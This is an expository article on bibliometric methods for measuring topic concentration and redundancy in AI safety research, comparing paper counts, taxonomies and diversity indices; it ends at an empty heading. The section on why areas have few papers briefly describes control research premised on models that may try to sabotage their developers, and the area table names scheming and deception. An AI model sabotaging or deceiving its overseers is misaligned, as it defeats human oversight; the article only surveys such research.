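# Measuring topic concentration and redundancy in AI safety research

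## What it means for a research field to be crowded or redundant

AI safety research is research on identifying, preventing and reducing unintended behaviour in AI systems. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a map of the field from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses roughly this definition, but other organisations define the field more broadly or more narrowly. The field was tiny until recently. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, counted 9 safety papers accepted by three big machine-learning conferences in 2019. For 2026 it counted 999, with one of the three conferences still to come.

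When a research field grows a hundredfold, its new members can open new topics, go deeper into old ones, or unknowingly repeat work others have already done. The published record should hold some evidence of which is happening. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, can help find that evidence, but counting papers is not enough.

AI safety research is broad. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, sorts technical safety research into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after release, and preparing society for failures and misuse.

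The work also appears in many places. Some of it is peer reviewed at the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, but much more is on arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before review or without it. Companies also publish results in their own reports. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, notes that the 60-page system cards OpenAI publishes about its models now contain a large amount of its public safety work. Other researchers write first, or only, for LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. One reason is speed. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, the head of the safety organisation Apollo Research complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) found that the habit of sharing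 ideas quickly across different media left the field opaque and hard for young researchers to enter.

### Five terms and 100 invented papers

Complaints that AI safety has become too narrow often combine several criticisms. The article in Transformer warns of groupthink, argues that research is concentrated in a few small clusters, and reports that specialists in language processing are tired of newcomers who "rediscover" existing methods. Each criticism could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own term.

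Concentration is the degree to which most papers fall within a few topics. Work is redundant when it adds little because other work has already answered the same question in the same way. A topic is crowded when it has so many researchers that an extra one adds less there than on another topic. Researchers consolidate when they converge on a topic or method because independent evidence favours it, and herd when they converge because others chose it, with little independent evidence.

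Take an invented field of 100 papers and ten topics, and arrange the papers in three ways.

| Arrangement | Papers on the largest topic | Papers on each of the other nine | Distinct answers | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided, no repeats | 73 | 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Even, many repeats | 10 | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Lopsided, many repeats | 73 | 3 | 40 | 60 |

In the lopsided field without repeats, one topic dominates, but every paper in it answers a different question. The even field is less healthy than it first looks, because each of its ten topics contains only two questions, and five teams have answered each question in the same way. In the lopsided field with repeats, the 73 papers on the largest topic give 13 distinct answers, while the 27 papers on other topics all differ.

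Finding redundancy requires looking at the work within each topic, not just counting the papers per topic. Of the three fields, the even one has the most repetition, but it would look best judged by those counts alone, and the two lopsided fields would look the same.

Some of those repeats are worth having, though. A second team that gets the same result by the same method has shown that the result was not a fluke. If one check per question is useful, the even field holds 20 answers, 20 useful checks and 60 papers that add little. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn of narrowing in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, but they also acknowledge that overlapping attention may help scientists replicate and extend one another's findings.

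Hao and colleagues' study of 41 million papers in the natural sciences, which does not cover AI safety, offers a real case in which spread and overlap seem to occur together. They took pairs of papers that cite the same earlier work and measured how much the two papers differed in subject. Pairs that did not cite each other typically differed more than pairs that did. However, the very closest non-citing pairs were much closer than the closest citing pairs, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of overlapping work by people unaware of one another. Part of that gap may exist because more than 90% of the 590 million pairs were non-citing, and a larger group is more likely to include a very close pair.

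The table does not show whether a topic is crowded, because that depends on how many good questions remain. Suppose the largest topic still has hundreds of them, while each small topic had only three, all now answered. A 74th paper on the large topic would then add more than a fourth paper on a small one, so the small topics would be the crowded ones. The large topic could also be crowded even if its 73 papers are all different, because the last 40 may settle points that hardly matter. Hao and colleagues compare crowding to many climbers taking the same route up a popular mountain while other, perhaps higher, mountains go unexplored. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos, 2022) cites an economic model that gives a reason to expect crowding, in which competing researchers over-invest in the areas that look most rewarding and explore the others too little.

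You need to know a field's history to tell consolidation from herding. Suppose the lopsided field without repeats formed by consolidation. Several teams might have tried all ten topics, found that the methods of one worked far better than the rest, and moved there. The 27 papers on the small topics would be what remains of those trials. If the field formed by herding, a famous laboratory might have published on one topic, funders paid for more of the same, and students gone where the supervisors and jobs were. Nobody would have compared the options before the crowd formed, and the 27 other papers would have come later, from people on the margins. The topic counts are identical in both cases, but the 27 papers differ in when they appeared, what they tested, and who read them before choosing a topic.

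Accusations of herding are claims about motives. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (the attempt to work out what happens inside a model, part by part) misguided. According to Transformer, he attributes it to the preferences of the AI company Anthropic's leadership and of associated grantmakers. His explanation may be right, but the size of the surge cannot confirm it.

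Funders and researchers have practical reasons to ask whether a field is crowded or redundant. Casper and colleagues hope that their priorities will inform research funding, and *Expert Survey* asked 53 specialists to judge the importance and tractability of 105 research areas in order to guide investment. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI* suggests that disagreements between two maps of the field can help funding agencies find neglected areas. People new to the field also need to know where another researcher would help. Klinger and colleagues argue that a field that keeps several approaches alive can switch to another if the dominant one turns out to have a hidden defect. A funder who mistakes consolidation for herding will pay people to work on ideas that the evidence already counts against, while one who mistakes herding for consolidation will leave the field dependent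 on an approach that few people have tested.

### The choices behind every measurement

To measure concentration or redundancy, a researcher has to decide which documents to include, what unit to count (a paper, an author, a grant), how to group the papers, how to score the groups, and what to compare the score with. Any of these decisions can change the result.

A study's corpus is the set of documents it counts, and AI safety has no natural one. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) points out that the field has no authoritative journal, no single category in the leading repositories and no accepted standard for what belongs. ETO therefore defined AI safety research as research focused on ensuring that AI systems do what they are meant to do, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world conditions. This definition includes explainability, bias and robustness to corrupted data, and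 excludes research agendas and most work on privacy. Staff at CSET labelled a sample of articles using the definition, and ETO trained a classifier on those labels and applied it to a large collection of English-language AI articles. ETO asks readers to treat the resulting totals as estimates.

ETO's *AI safety* page lists 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation. It gives this as 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports 2,328 over a slightly longer period, but it covers only three conferences and classifies fairness and explainability separately from safety. The first body of work is more than twenty times the size of the second, so there is no reason to expect the same topics to dominate both.

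Every corpus has gaps, and they are rarely random. The conference count misses workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, a limitation stated in its text. If work on the large topic in the invented field appeared at conferences and work on the small ones appeared on forums, a conference corpus would contain only the large topic. Arb Research includes forum posts, but it leaves out policy and misuse and acknowledges that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind that fits into a paper. Outsiders can't count the research that companies keep private, and Transformer reports that firms such as OpenAI and DeepMind have tightened their publication rules since about 2022.

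How crowded a field looks also depends on the unit counted. Counting papers gives the most weight to whoever writes the most. Counting authors shows where people are working, and counting grants shows where money went, which may be somewhere else. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of 18 research directions up to June 2026, concludes that funding and research attention rarely coincide, and that one tends to follow the other by years. Paper counts also depend on how papers are credited to organisations. In the conference count, Google DeepMind has 42 papers if only the lead organisation gets credit, and 107 if every affiliated author counts. Arb Research uses a larger unit, the research agenda, which its *Methodology* page describes as an abstraction that spans many papers and organisations. The same work can appear under several agendas.

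The next step is to group the papers by topic. One way is to write a taxonomy, a list of research areas, and have people or a language model sort the papers into it. Published lists for AI safety vary widely in length. The conference count uses 17 areas, Arb Research about 70 agendas, and *Expert Survey* 105 areas. A longer list can make the same papers look less concentrated. Splitting the invented field's 73-paper topic into ten nearly equal subtopics would give the field 19 topics, none with more than eight papers.

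The alternative is to derive the groups from the papers themselves. This usually starts with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar content lie close together. A language model produces the list from a paper's title and abstract. Hao and colleagues used 768 numbers for each paper, so each paper is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and the distance between two points roughly measures how alike the papers are.

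A cluster is a group of papers that an algorithm groups together because their texts or citations are similar. The algorithm doesn't need a list of topics beforehand; a researcher labels each cluster after reading some of its papers. This avoids the bias of choosing topics in advance, but the results depend on the algorithm's settings. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on AI bias, therefore regrouped its 692 abstracts under a second set of settings as a check. Arb Research tried automated clustering for its review, judged the results poor, and went back to sorting by hand.

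Citations can also help identify research areas. A citation network links each paper to the works it cites, while a co-authorship network links people who have written together. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) uses citations to find research areas, on the principle that papers about related problems tend to cite the same earlier work. This method can group two papers that address the same problem in different vocabulary. However, it can separate two papers with much the same content if they were written for communities that do not read each other's work, so it can miss redundant research.

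Once the papers are grouped by topic, a formula turns the groups into a score. The simplest score is the largest topic's share of papers, which is 73% in the lopsided fields and 10% in the even one. Diversity indices use the sizes of all the topics, and some also use how different the topics are from one another. Klinger and colleagues distinguish variety (how many topics there are), balance (how evenly papers are spread among them) and disparity (how different the topics are). All three invented fields have the same variety, with ten topics each. Only balance distinguishes the even field from the lopsided ones, and disparity can't be measured without knowing what the topics are about.

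A score of 73% is hard to judge without a comparison. One option is to compare it with earlier years. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, found that inequality among the sizes of AI topics fell until around 2012 and then rose. Another option is to compare different groups of researchers. Klinger and colleagues compared papers with company authors against the rest and found that the company papers were less diverse.

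The remaining option is a null model, a randomised version of the data that shows what score would arise by chance. If 100 papers fall at random into ten equally likely topics, the largest topic will typically hold about 15. A real field with 15 of its 100 papers in the largest of ten topics would therefore show no sign of convergence, even though the average topic holds only 10. Zhou and colleagues used a null model to test whether AI researchers keep to particular topics. They measured the overlap in authors between each pair of topics, then shuffled the author lists among all the papers and measured again, 1,000 times. Topics shared far more of their authors in the shuffled data than in the real data, so real authors do keep to a limited range of topics.

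This kind of null model can only rule out chance as the explanation for a topic's size. The topic with 73 papers would far exceed the threshold of 15 whether researchers chose it based on the evidence or because others were working on it.

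## Counts of AI safety papers by research area

The simplest way to look for concentration is to count the papers in each research area. The LessWrong count of conference papers does this for all 55,794 papers accepted by ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and by NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used each paper's title and abstract to classify it into one of four categories: AI safety; ethics and fairness; general capabilities; or truthfulness, reliability and explainability. It classified 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, then assigned each of those to one of 17 research areas.

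| Area | Subject | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | What happens inside a model | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | Resistance to inputs designed to fool a model | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find weaknesses | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | Filters and other protections around a model | 199 | 8.5% |
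| Scalable oversight | Supervising models whose work is hard to check | 164 | 7.0% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Tests of whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | Watching models in use for misbehaviour | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems interacting | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 | 1.5% |
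| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of goal-directed agents | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | Rules and institutions for AI | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control | Getting safe work from a model that may be hostile | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | Where AI is heading and how to respond | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | Models given deliberate flaws for study | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | AI's potential to help people cause biological harm | 3 | 0.1% |
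| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have morally important interests | 2 | 0.1% |

By number of papers, AI safety research is concentrated in its six largest areas, which hold 89% of the papers. The other eleven areas together hold 267 papers.

About nine-tenths of the 2,328 papers in the table date from 2024 or later. The three conferences accepted 9 safety papers in 2019, 26 in 2020, 31 in 2021, 48 in 2022, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026. The conferences also grew over this period, but safety's share of accepted papers still rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. The 2026 figures do not yet include NeurIPS, the largest of the three.

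Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The early lead is based on little data, since the conferences accepted only 105 safety papers in those three years.

A separate full-text search found ties to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. These counts are minimums, because the search probably missed about a tenth of affiliations. The dedicated safety community is publishing far more than in 2019, but most of the field's growth comes from researchers outside it.

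That makes the simplest versions of some herding accusations harder to sustain. Hendrycks argues that the preferences of one company and a few grantmakers explain the surge in interpretability. If so, their influence must reach well beyond the people they employ or fund, unless ties to them are much more common in interpretability than in other areas. That is possible, since outsiders may copy a famous laboratory. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, does dominate among papers that acknowledge charitable funding, with 120 crediting it and no more than about 10 crediting any other philanthropic funder.

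### A second count with almost the same labels

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025: the same three machine-learning conferences, a general AI conference, three on language processing and three on AI ethics. They were studying how safety research deals with racial harm, but their data can also be used to check the first count. They too had DeepSeek models read titles and abstracts, and they used 19 areas, the 17 above plus auditing and a category for harm and trustworthiness evaluations. They identified 2,182 safety papers.

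Interpretability is again the largest area, with 35% of the papers, and alignment training has a similar share in both counts. Adversarial robustness makes up 12.8% of the first count and 5.8% of the second, while red-teaming makes up 12.3% and 19.3%. Together they make up 25% of each count. The close match is partly luck, because the counts cover different conferences and years, but it suggests that many papers about attacking models could be given either label. An area with few papers may therefore look neglected only because similar work was counted under a neighbouring area.

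The two counts also show different trends. In the first, interpretability overtook adversarial robustness in 2023 to become the largest area. In the second, research on understanding models already made up 56% of safety papers in 2020 and fell to 33% by 2025, while research on attacks, defences and evaluations grew.

The rules for borderline papers probably explain much of the difference. Silva and Oduro count work on fooling language models as safety but classify the same kind of work on narrow image-recognition models as reliability, which excludes a lot of older robustness research from their count. They are more generous to interpretability, and include even papers on toy models as long as they offer general insight into how models work.

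Shares can also mislead about growth. Silva and Oduro's 2020 data include only 34 safety papers, so the 56% share that year means 19 papers, while the 33% share in 2025 means more than 400. Agent foundations went from six papers to about eight, but its share fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, and Silva and Oduro write that it almost disappeared. Its share fell because few people joined the area while other areas grew, not because people abandoned it.

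To see how far the labels depended on the model, Silva and Oduro ran a sample through a second one, Google's Gemma 4, with the same instructions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, a score that is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. On the broad group of areas that a paper belongs to, the models agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.83. They did worse on whether safety or ethics was central enough to a paper for it to count. Agreement was again 85%, but kappa was only 0.46, because most papers pass this test and two raters would often agree by accident. (A measure less sensitive to that imbalance gave 0.79.)

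The total depends heavily on whether safety must be a paper's central topic. The first pass produced 3,172 candidate safety papers, and the model then excluded nearly a third because it classified safety as a side note. Agreement between models is also limited evidence, since both used the same definitions. It shows that the instructions are fairly clear, but another researcher might have written different ones.

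### Where the field's boundary lies

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, drew the boundary very differently and included robustness and explainability in safety. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, and then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both.

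Silva and Oduro's corpus includes 4,317 of these papers. Both studies covered much the same conferences and used language models, but Silva and Oduro agreed with only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety labels, compared with 81% of their ethics labels. They classified 31% of the safety papers as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Some of these papers had used "safety" in a different sense, for example in work on cautious ways of learning by trial and error.

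Growth also looks smaller when safety is defined more broadly. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched for safety keywords at leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. They found about 600 papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. In the first count, safety's share rose from 1% to 6% over the same years. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) found that papers on "responsible AI", a broader label, increased by 29%, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024, while safety papers in the first count more than tripled. Broad definitions include subjects that were already well established, such as fairness, so most of the recent growth is in narrower safety research, which concerns advanced models and their misbehaviour.

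Chalkidis and Søgaard sort papers by the harm they address, and their largest areas are false information and discrimination. They have no category for interpretability because it isn't a harm. The area that looks most crowded in one taxonomy may therefore not exist in another, without either being wrong.

ETO's corpus extends well beyond conferences, and its definition is deliberately broad. Most of the labels used to train its classifier came from simple rules, many based on keywords. Staff tested these rules against articles that people had labelled, and ETO kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. The classifier repeats some of the rules' mistakes, and ETO acknowledges that it produces false positives.

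The total number of AI safety articles has grown with each release. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* reported about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023. Both put safety at roughly 2% of AI research. The latest data, for 2019 to 2024, include about 56,000 safety articles.

The counts in these releases are not directly comparable. American organisations had authors on 40% of the articles in the first release, 30% in the second and 21% in the third. The second release's share amounts to about 13,500 of 45,000 articles, but ETO now lists only 11,829 for the United States, even though the new period replaces 2018 with 2024, a much busier year. A real decline can't explain the drop, because American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024 in the same data. The drop probably reflects a change in the records,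 since ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate information about authors' affiliations. The same update gave adversarial machine learning its own page, although ETO's definition of safety also includes resistance to adversarial inputs.

### Research that conferences miss

Roytburg and Miller leave out arXiv papers because these have not been peer reviewed, because many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice, and because searching for them through networks of related work would distort a study of networks. These reasons are sensible for their purpose, but a study of concentration needs the preprints and forum posts.

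Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 links into research agendas. According to its *Methodology* page, the team collected arXiv papers containing phrases such as "AI safety", all papers by about 120 safety researchers, every Alignment Forum post, and LessWrong posts about AI. They added links from newsletters, Twitter, conference pages and workshops. A language model filtered the roughly 3,300 candidates and suggested an agenda for each. Because the model systematically left out relevant work, the team then reviewed and reclassified the filtered links by hand.

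Besides policy and misuse, the review leaves out general capability tests and anything private. It also says that a missing paper or researcher is not strong evidence of irrelevance. Growth in the number of links isn't strong evidence of growth in the field either. The review had about 200 links in 2023 and 300 in 2024, and it attributes the jump to 800 partly to having "looked harder". It estimates the field's actual growth at around 20% a year.

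Some errors remained after manual sorting. After publication, a reader from the research company AE Studio reported that three of its outputs were listed with correct links but apparently invented titles. A critique listed in the same section seemed not to exist, and its link was a placeholder. Three wrong titles hardly affect a count of 800 links, but they would affect any method that compares papers by title.

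The review shows how much an area's share depends on the number of categories in the taxonomy. Excluding work listed under companies, the review has about 770 entries under its agendas, with some papers entered more than once. The 14 interpretability agendas hold 202 of them, or 26%, close to the 28% in the conference count. The largest of these agendas, which covers sparse coding (a method for splitting a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts), has only 44 entries, or under 6%. The result for evaluations is quite different from the conference count. They have 183 entries, nearly as many as interpretability, although more than 50 of these describe attacks that the conference count would probably classify as red-teaming.

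Following citations is another way to find papers beyond conferences. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database built from a starting list of about 350 papers. Its creator gathered some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of these, then used Anthropic's Claude models to select those that were clearly about safety, which left almost 4,000. The creator warns that the database underrepresents blog posts and leans towards the starting papers. The second bias can distort measurements of concentration. If the starting list is heavy on one topic, other papers on that topic are more likely to cite three of its members, which would make the database look concentrated even if the field is not.

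Choosing institutions in advance creates a different bias. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large AI companies and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which they sorted into eight categories. Company papers concentrated on testing and on alignment (training models to behave as intended), while universities did most of the work on ethics and bias. Interpretability, which leads both conference counts, ranked behind those two areas at the companies.

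Strauss and colleagues took most of their data from OpenAlex, an open database of publications. It contained no papers from Anthropic, so they collected those from the company's website and did the same for OpenAI. They still seem to have missed the final version of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. All the OpenAI papers they included have fewer than 18,000 citations in total. Missing one such paper can greatly change a count of citations, though it barely affects a count of papers.

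Strauss and colleagues' results depend on whether they count citations or papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities, but only Google DeepMind has more papers than every one of them. These comparisons split each paper among its authors' institutions, so OpenAI gets half a paper if two of the four authors work there.

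| Corpus | Where the papers come from | Safety papers | Most prominent areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference count | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | Interpretability, alignment training |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | Interpretability, red-teaming |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading AI conferences, 2022–2025 | Over 2,000 in 2025 alone | False information, discrimination |
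| Strauss and colleagues | Eleven institutions, 2020–2025 | 1,178 | Testing and alignment (companies only) |
| Arb Research | Preprints, forums and other sites, 2024–2025 | About 800 links | Interpretability, evaluations |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | Data poisoning, fairness, explainability |

ETO's entry in the last column names some of its prominent, fast-growing clusters, since it did not rank areas by size.

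### Why an area may have few papers

Control is the clearest case of an area that looks tiny in one corpus and substantial in another. Control researchers assume that a model may be trying to sabotage them, and design ways to get useful work from it anyway. The conference count has 9 control papers in eight years, ranking the area thirteenth out of 17. Silva and Oduro have only two. Arb Research, however, lists 22 control entries from a single year, more than for all but four of its about 70 agendas. *The Guardrail*, a website that sorts new arXiv papers every day, makes control one of its ten main categories.

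Part of the gap probably comes from how papers were labeled, so a funder who saw only the conference figure might overestimate how neglected control is. The classifier assigned each paper to a single area, and a paper about detecting a model's hostile actions as they happen could go under monitoring, safeguards, or scheming and deception. Those three areas have 286 papers in total. If a tenth of them were control research, the total for control would quadruple.

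Publication habits probably explain some of the rest, because Arb Research includes forum posts and preprints that never reach a conference. The newness of control research is a weaker explanation, because monitoring, scheming and dangerous-capability evaluations also began from almost nothing in these proceedings, and each now has between 34 and 55 papers.

Companies may also be doing work they don't publish. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that public AI research fell between 2023 and 2024 at several institutions, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite reporting that the company may be holding papers back for competitive reasons. Their figures cover all generative AI research, so they don't measure how much safety work is missing or in which areas.

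Biorisk shows why checking a second corpus of papers may not be enough. The conference count has three papers on biorisk, Silva and Oduro have one, and Arb Research lists only six entries on tests for biological and chemical weapons capabilities. Chalkidis and Søgaard also read the technical reports and other documents that AI companies release with their models, and found growing attention in them to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, so the low paper counts may not mean that the topic is neglected. Researchers have reason to be careful with such results, because a detailed paper could help an attacker.

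The evidence for neglect is better for the risk that Chalkidis and Søgaard set out to investigate, which is that people who rely on AI will lose skills or become addicted to it. They found 10 papers on cognitive and mental health among about 18,000 conference papers in 2025. Two were about addiction and none were about deskilling. The companies' documents, a quite different kind of source, also contained little about them. Other academics and the media have given these subjects considerable attention, however, so the gap is in technical AI research and not in research as a whole.

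A low count can result from how a study defines AI safety. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified mention race. They acknowledge that this is partly because their rules usually classify work on social bias as ethics, so they added tests that do not depend on that classification. Across the safety and ethics classes, they found 254 papers with a focus on race, more than half of them at the three ethics conferences. Only three of these describe the racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Researchers do study race, but they mostly present the work as ethics, so a count restricted to AI safety would make this research look almost nonexistent.

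## Diversity indices and what they show

A list of 17 counts is hard to compare with another list, or with the same list a year later. Researchers who want to know whether a field is narrowing condense the counts into a single number called a diversity index. Ecologists use most of the same formulas for the species in a forest, and economists use one of them for the firms in a market.

A field becomes more diverse if its variety (the number of topics), balance (how evenly papers are spread across topics) or disparity (how different the topics are) increases, as van Dam (2019) explains in *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity*. Diversity indices combine these properties in different ways, and most leave out at least one. Two indices can therefore move in opposite directions on the same papers.

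### The formulas

In this table, pᵢ is topic i's share of the papers and n is the number of topics. The distance between topics i and j is dᵢⱼ, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different).

| Index | Formula | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy | H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ | Disparity |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | HHI = Σ pᵢ² | Disparity, and most of the effect of small topics |
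| Effective number of topics | (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)) | Disparity |
| Gini coefficient | Σ \|pᵢ − pⱼ\| / 2n, over all i and j | Disparity and variety |
| Rao-Stirling diversity | Σ pᵢ pⱼ dᵢⱼ, over all i ≠ j | Any resemblance that pairwise distances miss |
| Weitzman diversity | h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ₋₁, the distances at which topics join in a tree | Balance |

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain you would be about the topic of a paper drawn at random. It is 0 if every paper is on the same topic, and its maximum is ln n, when all n topics are the same size. Some studies use logarithms to base 2, which gives entropy in bits.

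The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the probability that two papers drawn at random, with replacement, have the same topic. Unlike entropy, it rises as a field becomes more concentrated. The index is the sum of the squared topic shares, so a topic with 1% of the papers adds only 0.0001.

Scores like 2.08 or 0.164 are hard to interpret on their own. The effective number of topics is easier to picture because it is the number of equally sized topics that would give the same score. It can be calculated as e raised to the power of the entropy, or as 1 divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Both results are Hill numbers, but they usually differ because they use different values of q, the parameter that determines how much weight large topics get. When q is 0, the effective number is the actual number of topics. It approaches the entropy version as q approaches 1, equals the Herfindahl-Hirschman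 version when q is 2, and approaches 1 divided by the largest topic's share as q grows without limit.

Effective numbers also behave more sensibly than entropy when a field grows. If two fields have equally uneven topics and none in common, pooling them doubles the effective number, which van Dam calls the replication principle. Entropy rises by only 0.69 nats (one bit), however diverse the fields were, so a small change in entropy can reflect a large change in diversity.

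In the invented field with 73 papers on one topic and three on each of nine others, the effective number of topics is 3.2 by entropy and 1.8 by squared shares. The even field scores 10 on both measures, although 80 of its 100 papers are repeats.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality, so it is 0 for ten topics of equal size and also for a hundred. In *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, Leydesdorff (2018) treats this as an advantage. He argues that Rao-Stirling diversity leaves open how variety and balance should be combined, and proposes measuring variety, balance and disparity separately, using the Gini coefficient for balance.

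Rao-Stirling diversity is the average distance between the topics of two papers drawn at random. It is partly named after Andy Stirling, who set out the approach in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* (2007). If every pair of different topics is at distance 1, the formula reduces to 1 minus the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. When distances vary, two similar topics add less to the score than two very different ones.

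Analysts have to choose among many ways to measure the distances. Pairwise distances can also miss how categories overlap as a group. Van Dam gives the example of three industries that each employ three occupations. In one version, all three industries share one occupation, and in the other, each pair shares a different one. The distances between the industries are the same in both versions, so Rao-Stirling diversity is too, even though the first version has seven occupations in total and the second has six. Van Dam's own measure, which accounts for the overlap across all the industries at once, is 2.08 for the first version and 1.89 for the second.

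Weitzman diversity is calculated from a tree of topics. An algorithm builds the tree by joining the two closest topics, then the next closest pair of topics or groups, until everything is connected. The score is the sum of the distances at which the joins happen. If two topics are 0.2 apart and a third is 0.9 from both, the score is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. The number of papers on each topic doesn't affect the score. If the third topic consists of a single paper and someone reclassifies it under one of the other two, the score drops from 1.1 to 0.2.

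### The 17 conference areas worked through

The LessWrong count of conference papers does not include a diversity index. The calculations below are new and use only the count's published totals for the 17 areas.

Each area's share is its number of papers divided by 2,328. One index uses the square of each share, and the other uses each share multiplied by its logarithm.

| Area | Papers | Share (p) | p² | −p ln p |
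|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 0.282 | 0.0796 | 0.357 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 0.196 | 0.0385 | 0.320 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 0.128 | 0.0164 | 0.263 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 0.123 | 0.0151 | 0.258 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 0.085 | 0.0073 | 0.210 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 0.070 | 0.0050 | 0.187 |
| The other 11 areas, calculated separately and added | 267 | 0.115 | 0.0020 | 0.483 |
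| Total | 2,328 | 1 | 0.1639 | 2.078 |

The effective number of areas is about 8.0 by entropy (e^2.078) and about 6.1 by squared shares (1/0.1639). The field therefore has 17 areas but is about as diverse as one with six or eight equally sized areas. Using only the largest area's share gives an effective number of about 3.5 (1/0.282).

The small areas explain the gap between 8.0 and 6.1. The eleven smallest areas contribute 23% of the entropy but only 1% of the sum of squares. A researcher worried that one or two areas dominate could reasonably use squared shares. One more interested in whether small areas such as control or biorisk research are surviving would do better with entropy or the raw counts.

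Both figures depend heavily on how the taxonomy divides topics. Adversarial robustness and red-teaming are obvious candidates for merging, since two studies using almost the same labels divided such work very differently. Together they have 584 papers, a share of 0.251. Merging them replaces their squared shares, 0.0164 and 0.0151, with a single squared share of 0.0629. This raises the sum of squared shares to 0.1953 and lowers the effective number of topics from 6.1 to about 5.1.

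Interpretability could just as easily be counted as two areas, since Arb Research divides it into 14 agendas. Splitting it into equal halves replaces its squared share of 0.0796 with two squares of 0.0199. The sum falls to 0.1241, and the effective number rises to about 8.1. The entropy-based effective number is 8.0 without either change, 6.7 with the merger, and 9.7 with the split.

The effective number of topics has ranged from 5.1 to 8.1 in these examples, even though the papers stayed the same. A reported fall from eight topics to five would look like a dramatic narrowing of the field. Such numbers are worth comparing only if they come from the same taxonomy, applied in the same way.

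Dividing the entropy by its maximum, ln n, does not solve the problem. This ratio is 0.73 for the original 17 areas, 0.69 after the merger and 0.79 after the split.

Rao-Stirling diversity is less vulnerable to arbitrary splits if the distances between areas are accurate. If all distances are 1, the conference papers score 0.836, and splitting interpretability into two arbitrary halves raises the score to 0.876. But the halves would be very similar, and if the distance between them is 0.1, the split raises the score only to 0.840. The conference count doesn't include distances, so anyone calculating the real score would first have to estimate them from the papers' texts or citations.

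### Why larger corpora score as more diverse

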